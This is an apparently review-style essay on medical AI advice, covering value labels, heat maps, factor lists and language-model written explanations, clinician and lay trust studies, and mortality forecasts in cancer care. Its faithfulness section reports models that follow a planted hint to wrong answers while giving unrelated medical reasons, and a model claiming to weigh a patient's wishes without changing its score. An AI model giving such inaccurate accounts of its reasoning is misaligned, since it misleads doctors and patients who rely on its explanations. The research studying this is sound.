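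The label would work somewhat like a nutrition label on food. It might show whether a system leans towards aggressive or cautious treatment, and whether someone has tuned it to serve a hospital's or an insurer's finances. In the proposal's example, a 60-year-old man has back pain. A system that a hospital has set up to earn money from each procedure recommends a scan, while an insurer's system recommends waiting. Both answers are medically defensible, but a label could show the doctor who had shaped the advice and in which direction.

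Part of the label would come from the developer and part from testing the system on dilemmas like those in ValuePrism, to show how closely its choices matched those of groups such as doctors, patients and insurers. This comparison requires much better data on how people make such decisions, which *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) proposes to collect internationally.

A single score for each model would be misleading. GPT-5.2's default aggressiveness was 4 in Basu's heart case and 3 in the cancer case. The models in ValuePrism had varied priorities, while those in the rare-disease study all favoured justice, so a score would partly reflect which dilemmas the testers chose. It would also need updating with each new version of the model. A hospital could change the system's leaning just by rewriting its instructions, as Yu and colleagues did when they told GPT-4 to answer as an insurer.

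None of these studies tested whether a label would change what doctors do. A label might make them defer less, or it might reassure them that someone else had already checked the system's values. A doctor who reads that a system tends to recommend aggressive treatment knows which way its advice may be off, but still has to ask how much treatment the patient wants.

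## How explanations are supposed to help, and what heat maps and factor lists did

Unlike a label, which would describe a system's leanings in general, an explanation comes with each recommendation, so it could help a doctor decide whether to follow that one. In a study of an admissions tool for cancer patients with COVID-19, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues asked 23 health professionals what they expected from such software, and 20 wanted to know which factors had contributed to its recommendation (*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, 2023). US regulators have also asked developers to make a model's logic clear enough for clinicians to review.

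### Evidence or reassurance

An explanation can work as evidence. Suppose software reports a broken rib and draws a box on the X-ray. The doctor looks inside the box and follows the advice if a fracture is visible, or rejects it if not.

An explanation can also reassure a doctor, who takes the fact that the software gave a reason as a sign of competence and follows the advice without checking it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites research in which giving people an explanation raised their trust, whatever the explanation's quality.

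The two accounts make different predictions:

| | If explanations work as evidence | If explanations work as reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust ratings | Rise for a good system, fall for a bad one | Rise for any system |
| Accuracy when the AI is right | Rises | Rises |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Rises | Falls |

For a reasonably good system, the predictions differ only in the last row. Higher trust ratings therefore can't show which account is correct, and neither can higher overall accuracy. Suppose that, for yes-or-no diagnoses, an explanation makes doctors follow right advice *u* percentage points more often and wrong advice *v* points more often. If a share *p* of the advice is wrong, their accuracy changes by

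(1 − *p*) × *u* − *p* × *v*

An explanation that works as evidence leads doctors to follow the AI more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong, and both changes improve accuracy. One that only reassures might lead them to follow it 10 percentage points more often in both cases. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, accuracy would still rise by 8 points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10), because the doctors would be deferring more to a good system. A sentence praising the software might have the same effect.

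Explanations that look confusing or wrong may also lead a doctor to follow the system less often, including when the system is right.

### What a check costs

Whether people use an explanation as evidence depends largely on how much work it takes to do so. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. As a rough rule, if a share *p* of the advice is wrong and someone would spend *L* minutes to avoid one error, a reliable check is worth making when it takes less than *p* × *L* minutes.

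Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time and its user would spend 30 minutes to avoid an error. Checking its advice is then worth up to 3 minutes of her time. If the only way to check is to do the task from scratch, which takes 5 minutes, she will accept the advice unchecked. An explanation that cuts the check to 1 minute makes checking worthwhile, but one that takes 4 minutes to work through is still too slow, so it can only reassure her or put her off the advice.

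Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 participants, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, where working alone took more effort, explanations reduced over-reliance. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more, and it also fell when the researchers paid more for right answers.

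This kind of help suits mazes unusually well, because finding a way out can take minutes, but anyone can check whether a highlighted path runs into a wall. Fok and Weld think most tasks are different. They list 29 tasks from earlier studies and judge that the explanation let people verify the answer in only five, including maze solving and trivia questions. In all five, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI did alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it was also true without the explanation.

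The split may be less clean than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known and may have been more likely to call an explanation verifiable if it had worked. None of the five successes was a medical task.

Explanations of medical AI recommendations are often hard to check. A heat map shows where the software found something, but the doctor still has to decide what it is. A factor list might show that age and a low oxygen level raised a patient's risk score, but it gives the doctor nothing to compare the score with. An all-clear is even harder to check, because there is no tumour for a box to mark, so this kind of explanation offers little protection against the omission errors in the mammography studies.

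Doctors may do better when they can settle the question by looking at the original image. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a recent experiment on spotting fluid around the lungs, found that verifiable explanations helped participants check the X-ray itself. However, the wrong advice always came with the same six X-rays, so its effects are hard to separate from the difficulty of those images.

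### Heat maps on a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps help clinicians catch a faulty AI. They ran their trial in 2022 and early 2023 and published it in JAMA. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was causing a patient's breathing to fail.

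Each clinician judged two cases alone and then six with an AI's ratings of the three diagnoses. In three of those six cases the ratings came from a standard model, and in the other three they came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the chest X-ray.

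Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a trade news report, gives their accuracy with it:

| | AI's rating only | AI's rating and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

With the biased model, the heat maps made no significant difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial can't show whether they helped a little, did nothing or did some harm. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points below their unaided accuracy, so the heat maps failed as a safeguard against a biased model.

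For patients over 80, the heat maps gave a clue to the model's bias by highlighting areas of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. To use the clue, a clinician had to work out that the model was treating thin bones as a sign of age, and age as a sign of pneumonia. That is hard to infer from a patch of colour, especially since ribs overlap the lungs on a chest X-ray and a patch over bone can look like a patch over lung. AuntMinnieEurope reports that two thirds of the participants didn't know an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so they had little reason to look for the clue.

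### When heat maps raised accuracy

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes nearly the same experiment in a factory and in radiology. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens plant inspected pictures of circuit boards for defects. In the second, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw an AI's score for each image, and a random half of each group also saw a heat map.

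| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: followed right AI | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers: overruled wrong AI | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: followed right AI | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: overruled wrong AI | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers used the heat maps as evidence. They followed more of the correct scores and overruled more of the wrong ones. The radiologists followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that the heat maps mostly reassured them. One likely reason is that X-rays are harder to check. A worker who looks at the highlighted part of a circuit board can usually see whether a component is missing, but colouring a faint shadow on an X-ray doesn't make it easier to interpret.

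The radiologists still did better overall with heat maps. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without lesions, rose from 79.1% to 83.8%. The published figures imply that the AI was wrong on only five of the 50 images, so following it more often helped more than it hurt. By the formula above, the radiologists gained about 0.9 × 9.7 points on images the AI scored correctly and lost about 0.1 × 6.9 points on those it got wrong, a net gain of 8 points in plain accuracy.

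The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heat maps, but they correctly cleared about 77% of the healthy X-rays with heat maps and 68% without. A heat map can't prove that an X-ray is clear, so this improvement again suggests that the heat maps reassured the radiologists, although they might have shown some radiologists that the software was reacting to something harmless.

The fall in overruling is the less certain result, because it rests on five images and Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for it. They had predicted that heat maps would help people overrule wrong advice, but the medical experiment showed no sign of this.

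The type of explanation also matters. In an experiment published in Radiology in 2024, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and three other organisations had 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the areas on which the AI based its diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease to compare with their patient's.

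| Physicians' accuracy | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference in the first row is clear, but the one in the second could easily be chance. With boxes, physicians spent less time on the advice (about 19 seconds instead of 23) and followed it more quickly, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that the boxes reassured them.

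Boxes probably worked as evidence for some of the X-rays. One showed a broken rib, which is easy to overlook but easier to see once someone points to it. When the AI correctly reported the fracture, 64% of physicians shown boxes got the diagnosis right, compared with 46% of those shown the example.

Every physician in this experiment saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none. Three radiologists drew the boxes and chose the examples by hand, and real software may produce worse ones. Some heat map methods give much the same picture whatever the model has learned.

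The physicians' own ratings were a poor guide to how the explanations affected their accuracy. They rated the advice about equally useful with either type of explanation and were about equally confident in their diagnoses, even though their accuracy differed by 7.5 points between the two types when the AI was right.

### Factor lists and treatment for sepsis

Explanations of treatment advice are even harder to check, because often nobody knows which treatment is best. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied how 24 intensive care clinicians used an AI that recommends sepsis treatment. The AI had learned from past patients' records and suggested doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers chose moments when its advice differed from what clinicians had usually done.

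Each clinician decided on treatment for four patients while thinking aloud. They had no AI for the first patient and a plain text recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a chart of the five factors that had most influenced the recommendation. For the fourth, the chart compared five possible treatments and showed how often past clinicians had chosen each.

On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the factor chart than with the plain text, and its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positive. However, their confidence in the treatments they chose didn't change significantly.

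Their choices hardly changed either. They chose the treatment the AI recommended about 42% of the time with each of the three displays, compared with 33% when they couldn't see its recommendation, a difference of about two out of 24 decisions per display. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison.

Although the figure held steady at 42%, clinicians used the advice in very different ways. Seven ignored it throughout, usually because they were already sure what to do. Two always accepted at least part of it. One of them saw on the chart of alternatives that the recommended treatment had the highest score and said, "Well then I'm gonna have to go with that." Three others either followed the advice completely or rejected it, depending on how unsure they were.

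The other twelve negotiated. They might accept the fluids but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or hold back one treatment to see how the patient responded to the other. These clinicians rated the AI most useful and used the charts most, though sometimes as grounds to disagree with it. One rejected a recommendation because they couldn't see why low blood urea was a reason to give fluids.

That objection was fair, because the factor chart didn't explain the treatment. The system sorted patients into 750 groups, then recommended a treatment for each group. The chart showed why a patient belonged to her group. A clinician could check that every factor was correct and still not know whether the treatment would work. Eleven of the 24 said they would rather examine the patient at the bedside, for example by raising her legs to see how her circulation responds to extra fluid.

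Nobody knows whether negotiation leads to better treatment. With the AI, clinicians agreed less often with the choice most senior doctors had made unaided (50% of the time instead of 63%). Of the 36 decisions that departed from that choice, only six fully matched the AI's. The other 30 fully matched neither, so clinicians who departed from the senior doctors' choice were mostly not just copying the AI.

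### Trust and decision quality across studies

On average, explainability correlates only weakly with trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from all fields and found a correlation of 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). The square of this correlation is about 0.04, so differences in explainability account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. Part of the correlation may arise because people who already trust a system find it easier to understand.

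Results for clinicians are similarly mixed. The systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* includes seven studies of medical imaging. Explanations raised trust in four and had little or no effect in two, while the seventh was inconclusive. Wysocki and colleagues gave the health professionals in their study the factors they had asked for, but trust, satisfaction and understanding didn't improve significantly.

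Explanations may even lower trust. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians, nearly all of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They did this first alone, then with an AI's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the image with ones the AI had learned from.

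| | Alone | With AI's estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

On average, the explanations made a significant difference only to confidence, but participants varied widely. One agreed with the AI on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some wrote that the explanations helped them, but one "found the explanations very confusing". With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest average effect.

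The participants who said the explanations had helped were mostly the ones whose estimates improved, but this pattern can't be relied on elsewhere. Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much it influenced their prescriptions. They also cite one in which explanations of wrong recommendations made clinicians' choices of antidepressants worse.

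Comparing an AI with explanations to the same AI without them shows whether the explanations improve decisions. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a meta-analysis of 44 studies from nine papers that made this comparison. People did better with an explained AI than with no help, but not significantly better than with the AI's output alone.

An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons shows how easily explanations can get credit for the AI's accuracy. The neurosurgeons were right on 82.5% of brain scans when working alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The heat map added only 0.8 points of the 6-point gain, and that difference was not significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the review that describes this experiment, questions how much such heat maps add to the AI's prediction. It rated only eight of its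 studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

Of the studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 53 dealt with explanations or with displays of the AI's uncertainty. Thirty-eight of these reported benefits, such as better accuracy. Twenty-two found that some formats added mental effort or led people to think the AI was more certain than it was, so at least seven studies must have found both benefits and drawbacks.

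## What written reasoning from language models does

Doctors can often see when a heat map highlights the wrong part of a scan, but a bad written explanation is harder to spot. In one case from a large dermatology experiment, an AI mistook an odd-looking but harmless mole for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The explanation shown with the prediction included the statement "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but many harmless moles are also slightly asymmetric. If the AI had predicted that the mole was harmless, a language model could have written an equally fluent paragraph supporting that prediction. Dermatologists could use the text as evidence because they know how much asymmetry to worry about. Most patients don't, so the text could only reassure them that the prediction was right.

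### Skin diagnosis by lay people and doctors

The mole comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Nature Medicine published in August 2026. The study tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, who each judged 12 photographs of skin with and without an AI's help. One group saw only the AI's prediction and how confident it was. The others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images.

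The lay people had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The AI was right about 10 of each person's 12 photographs. With its help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, mostly because people recognised more of the harmless moles. The change depended on the format and on whether the AI was right:

| Shown to lay people | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
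| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the largest effect on both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice, as one would expect if they mainly reassured people. Wrong advice did more harm with a written explanation than with the prediction alone, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

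Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. They would therefore improve overall accuracy unless the AI was wrong more than about 42% of the time, though this measure counts a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm.

Three dermatologists rated the explanations for accuracy and usefulness. When the AI was right, lay people did better with written explanations than with heat maps or similar images. The gap was most noticeable among explanations the dermatologists had rated poorly, where written ones beat heat maps by about 12 points. Zewe's MIT news report, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. One reason may be that a vague statement is hard to refute. GPT-4V rarely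 invented signs of disease, but it often cited features that were only partly present or hard to make out, and a phrase like "irregular border" fits almost any mole to some degree.

When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy. Zewe reports that people were more confident in their wrong answers.

The physicians had the much harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph alone. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The finding that doctors did best with no explanation rests on this 8-point difference, which could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 21 points worse with the written explanation to 4 points better. It's safer to conclude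 that the study found no sign that adding written explanations made the physicians more accurate.

Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their expertise, but the physicians also had few right answers to abandon. The AI was wrong in about 2.5 of each physician's 12 cases, or about 380 cases in total. If the physicians' first answers were right 11.5% of the time in those cases, only about 44 were right. The lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could drop much more.

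A fairer test of expertise compares the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. The students were about 7 percentage points more likely to be "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. This suggests that experience helps. But a student who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and then made a different mistake would also count as deferential, so some of the gap may reflect diagnostic skill rather than deference.

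Written explanations helped physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with explanations and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. A physician probably compares the text with what she already knows and becomes less sure if the two don't match.

The researchers also had half the participants judge each photograph before seeing the AI's output, while the other half saw the output first. Final accuracy was about the same, but seeing the output first seemed to make more people deferential. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 percentage points and was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in those who read written explanations, and Columbia DBMI highlights this as a weak point in the protection that expertise gives. But the 153 physicians were split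 into eight groups, so 19 points is a difference of about four people.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have given GPT-4V's explanations a confident tone. GPT-4V is also an old model. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but there is little reason to expect it to write less fluently when it is wrong.

### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

One study suggests that written reasoning can help doctors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from an image quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine. One group worked without AI. The other three received output from GPT-4, one as a short answer, one as a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, and one as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

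| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. (The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong.)

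Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors. Their figures support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses, which may have led radiologists to consider no others. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who read the short answer.

The group shown step-by-step reasoning did better partly because it got better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when told to reason step by step and 15 when it gave a short answer. The extra case could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point gap between the two groups. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every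 format. This comparison left out the cases where the format could have mattered most, so it doesn't settle whether the reasoning itself helped.

The radiologists also showed little sign of checking the reasoning closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they agreed with it 91% of the time if the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94% if it contained errors, though they may have recognised the diagnosis themselves. They rated the formats about equally helpful, although they diagnosed more accurately with some than with others.

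The two studies mostly tested different things. Xu's group added text to a fixed prediction, while Spitzer's group changed the prompt, which changed both the diagnosis and the text. No radiologist in Spitzer's study saw a diagnosis on its own, since even the short answers averaged 63 words. The radiologists were also working in their own field, whereas Xu's physicians were identifying skin diseases they seldom got right. Both results are compatible with a small benefit for doctors. The confidence interval for Xu's physicians includes a benefit from written reasoning of up to 4.4 points, and Spitzer's interval for the benefit of step-by-step reasoning over short answers begins at 0.3.

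### Reading the explanation instead of the evidence

A reader who can't check an answer has to judge it from the text alone. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied this situation using science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, and the problems were too hard for most of them. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

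| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The second column of percentages follows from the published accuracy figures. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. That seems too strong, because in the table both kinds of text made people accept about 15 percentage points more of the right answers but only 2 to 5 points more of the wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, the increase for wrong answers could easily be chance. So readers did get some information from the text, but it didn't help them much. Even in the best groups, people judged only 60% of answers correctly, when guessing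 would have given them 50%.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied the opposite situation, in which participants could open the evidence with one click. They asked 208 lay people to assess eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and showed how certain it was. About two thirds of the participants also read a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. Everyone could open the two documents the verdict was based on, and then chose whether to use it or do more research.

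The explanations did not change how often people followed the AI or how much they said they trusted it. People followed wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict, and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty. These differences are well within what chance would produce.

People read less of the evidence when they were given an explanation. Without one, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. People who trusted the system more also tended to use the explanations more and the evidence less. These correlations were weak (0.26 and −0.29), and the direction of cause is unclear. Distrust may lead people to check, but checking may also turn up errors that lower their trust.

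Reading less evidence did no measurable harm in this experiment, probably because nearly everyone still opened some of it. This result may not hold in a hospital. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people had to follow links to outside sources to see the evidence, and they followed at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. Participants in Warren and colleagues' own experiment could also choose "do more research" without penalty, while a doctor who does more research keeps other patients waiting.

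### Moral advice with and without reasons

People seem to respond mainly to the recommendation itself on questions of value, even though reasons ought to matter more when no test result can settle the question. In *Justification optional* (2026), Krügel and colleagues gave 1,269 people advice on a moral dilemma about sacrificing someone, either with or without a short justification. The justification did not make people more likely to accept the advice, whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from a human moral adviser. The researchers suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma, whatever the argument for it.

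Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found much the same with everyday problems. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. In their third experiment, 663 people marked what he should do on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic, then talked to a chatbot about other matters. The chatbot then recommended the selfish choice, and they answered again. It gave sensible reasons, no reasons (just a restatement of the problem, to match the length), or absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated.

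Advice given without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish choice. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points when the advice came with sensible reasons. That difference was not significant, but the experiment may have been too small to detect a slight effect. Advice with absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues think that people check only whether advice "seems good enough" and follow it if nothing looks obviously wrong.

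People rated the chatbot more trustworthy when it gave sensible reasons than when it gave none, even though the reasons had not clearly made it more persuasive. In the second experiment, some participants first talked to a version that gave useless advice, such as suggesting daily interpretive dance to fix a group project whose members weren't doing their share. They trusted the chatbot much less, but its later advice on the dilemma influenced them just as much.

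These findings suggest that the agent's recommendation alone may have been enough to lead people in the ACPAgent workshops to endorse the opposite of their own choice about CPR. The workshops didn't show whether the recommendation or the reasons given for it had this effect. The comparison is loose, though, because the findings come from judgments about someone else's laptop, while the workshops concerned people's own end-of-life care.

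In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 people a moral scenario with an AI's step-by-step reasoning and verdict, after planting errors in much of the reasoning. Readers reported an error in 69% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and 66% where it contained an invented detail, but only 39% where it left out an important step. They also reported errors in 16% of sound explanations. Participants were asked directly whether there was an error, so people reading for their own purposes would probably notice fewer. A confident tone made readers less likely to report errors but had no significant effect on how much they said they trusted the AI.

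Trust depended mostly on whether people agreed with the verdict (a correlation of 0.82). For a patient, omissions are the most worrying errors. An argument for dialysis may contain no false statement but leave out the hours spent in hospital each week, and an 84-year-old who has never had dialysis may not notice what is missing.

### Whether the reasons determined the answer

An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the answer. It can be medically correct without being faithful. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia because an earlier doctor wrote "probable pneumonia" in the record, but cites the patient's fever and cough as its reasons. The patient does have both symptoms, but the model did not base its diagnosis on them.

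A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, by generating one likely word after another. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that nothing in this process guarantees that the stated reason is the real one. Grading the explanation for medical accuracy doesn't show whether it is. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

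Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. The models normally answered 86% to 92% of them correctly. When the researchers added a line hinting that a particular wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half of cases, though it followed the hint about as often as the others. The explanations that left out the hint gave medical reasons for the wrong answer, so a reader would have seen no sign that the hint had produced it.

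A second test by the same group is harder to interpret. The models listed their reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question, and the researchers blanked out one quoted passage at a time. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, but the other steps may still have contributed to it. If a patient has chest pain, an abnormal electrocardiogram and a blood test that shows heart damage, all three support a diagnosis of heart attack, and it would still be the likely diagnosis if any one of them were hidden. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

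The same caution applies to *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026), which tested six models on 150 exam questions. Removing a medical concept that a model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. The figure was lower for right answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%), which the researchers take as a sign that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and add the reasons later. But the gap could also arise because easy questions tend to contain several clues that are each enough to answer them, and because a model with low confidence in its answer may change it after almost any edit. Rewording the questions was enough to change between 10% and 51% of answers, depending on the model.

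Their other main result is that, on average, a pair of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Some of the low overlap may come from different wording. Still, if two models give a doctor the same diagnosis but different reasons, the doctor can't assume that either model's reasons led to its diagnosis.

Unfaithful explanations can raise trust because readers judge the text, and the text can be just as good when the answer is wrong. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and writes a convincing explanation for 95% of its answers, right or wrong. A patient who reads a convincing explanation has learned nothing, and the chance that the answer is right is still 80%. Now suppose a dermatologist can see through half of the convincing explanations for wrong answers, so that only 47.5% of wrong answers convince her. If she finds an explanation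 convincing, the chance that the answer is right is

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.475) = 89%

The patient may find the same paragraph more impressive than she does, but it gives only her some grounds for trust.

Several findings fit this account. In Xu's experiment, a separate image classifier made the predictions and GPT-4V wrote the explanations, so GPT-4V could not report what had determined the predictions. Lay people still followed the AI most when they read these explanations. Palod and colleagues cite research by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw explanations one at a time rated unfaithful ones as highly as genuine ones. Afolabi and colleagues asked ten lay people and five physicians to rate the three models' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, while the lay people rated all three about equally well.

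An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it mentions something the reader can check, such as a mole's irregular border. Checking is much harder when the recommendation depends on the patient's values. Suppose a model recommends comfort care and writes that it did so because the patient values her independence. She may know that she does, but not whether that affected the recommendation. In Basu's pilot, one model wrote that it had taken a patient's wish for quality of life into account, although its score had not changed. To detect this, the patient or her doctor would have to ask again with the opposite preference and see whether the recommendation changed.

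## End-of-life care: forecasts of death and predictions of what a patient would want

A patient who doubts a model's advice can tell it she wants the opposite and see whether the recommendation changes. Near the end of life, many patients are too ill to do that, and doctors and relatives decide for them. Some tools give doctors forecasts of who will die soon or show them what other doctors would do. Others, called preference predictors, estimate what the patient would have chosen.

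### Forecasts that prompt a conversation

When a patient has only 6 to 12 months to live, cancer doctors recognise it less than half the time, and most people with cancer die without a recorded discussion of what they want. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) tested a remedy at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics.

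An algorithm used health records to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every Thursday, clinicians received an email comparing how many conversations about patients' illness and goals they and their colleagues had recorded. The email linked to a list of the highest-risk patients with appointments the following week, limited to six patients and to those with a risk of at least 10%. The list described them only as patients who might benefit from such a conversation. Clinicians also got a text reminder on the morning of the appointment unless they had opted out.

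The clinics adopted the system in stages, in random order. With the system, clinicians recorded a conversation at 15.2% of visits by high-risk patients, compared with 3.6% without it. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported similar figures after 40 weeks (13.5% and 3.4%). Among patients who died, 7.5% with the system and 10.4% without it had received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days. Hospice enrolment, intensive care and deaths in hospital did not change significantly.

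The evidence on late treatment is weaker than the evidence on conversations. The odds of late treatment fell by about 30% in the raw figures and by 75% in the published estimate, which adjusts for clinic and time period. Most of the estimated effect therefore depends on the adjustment, and only 24 patients in the comparison group received late treatment. Among the high-risk patients, whom the prompts targeted, the rate fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%, and the adjusted effect was not statistically significant.

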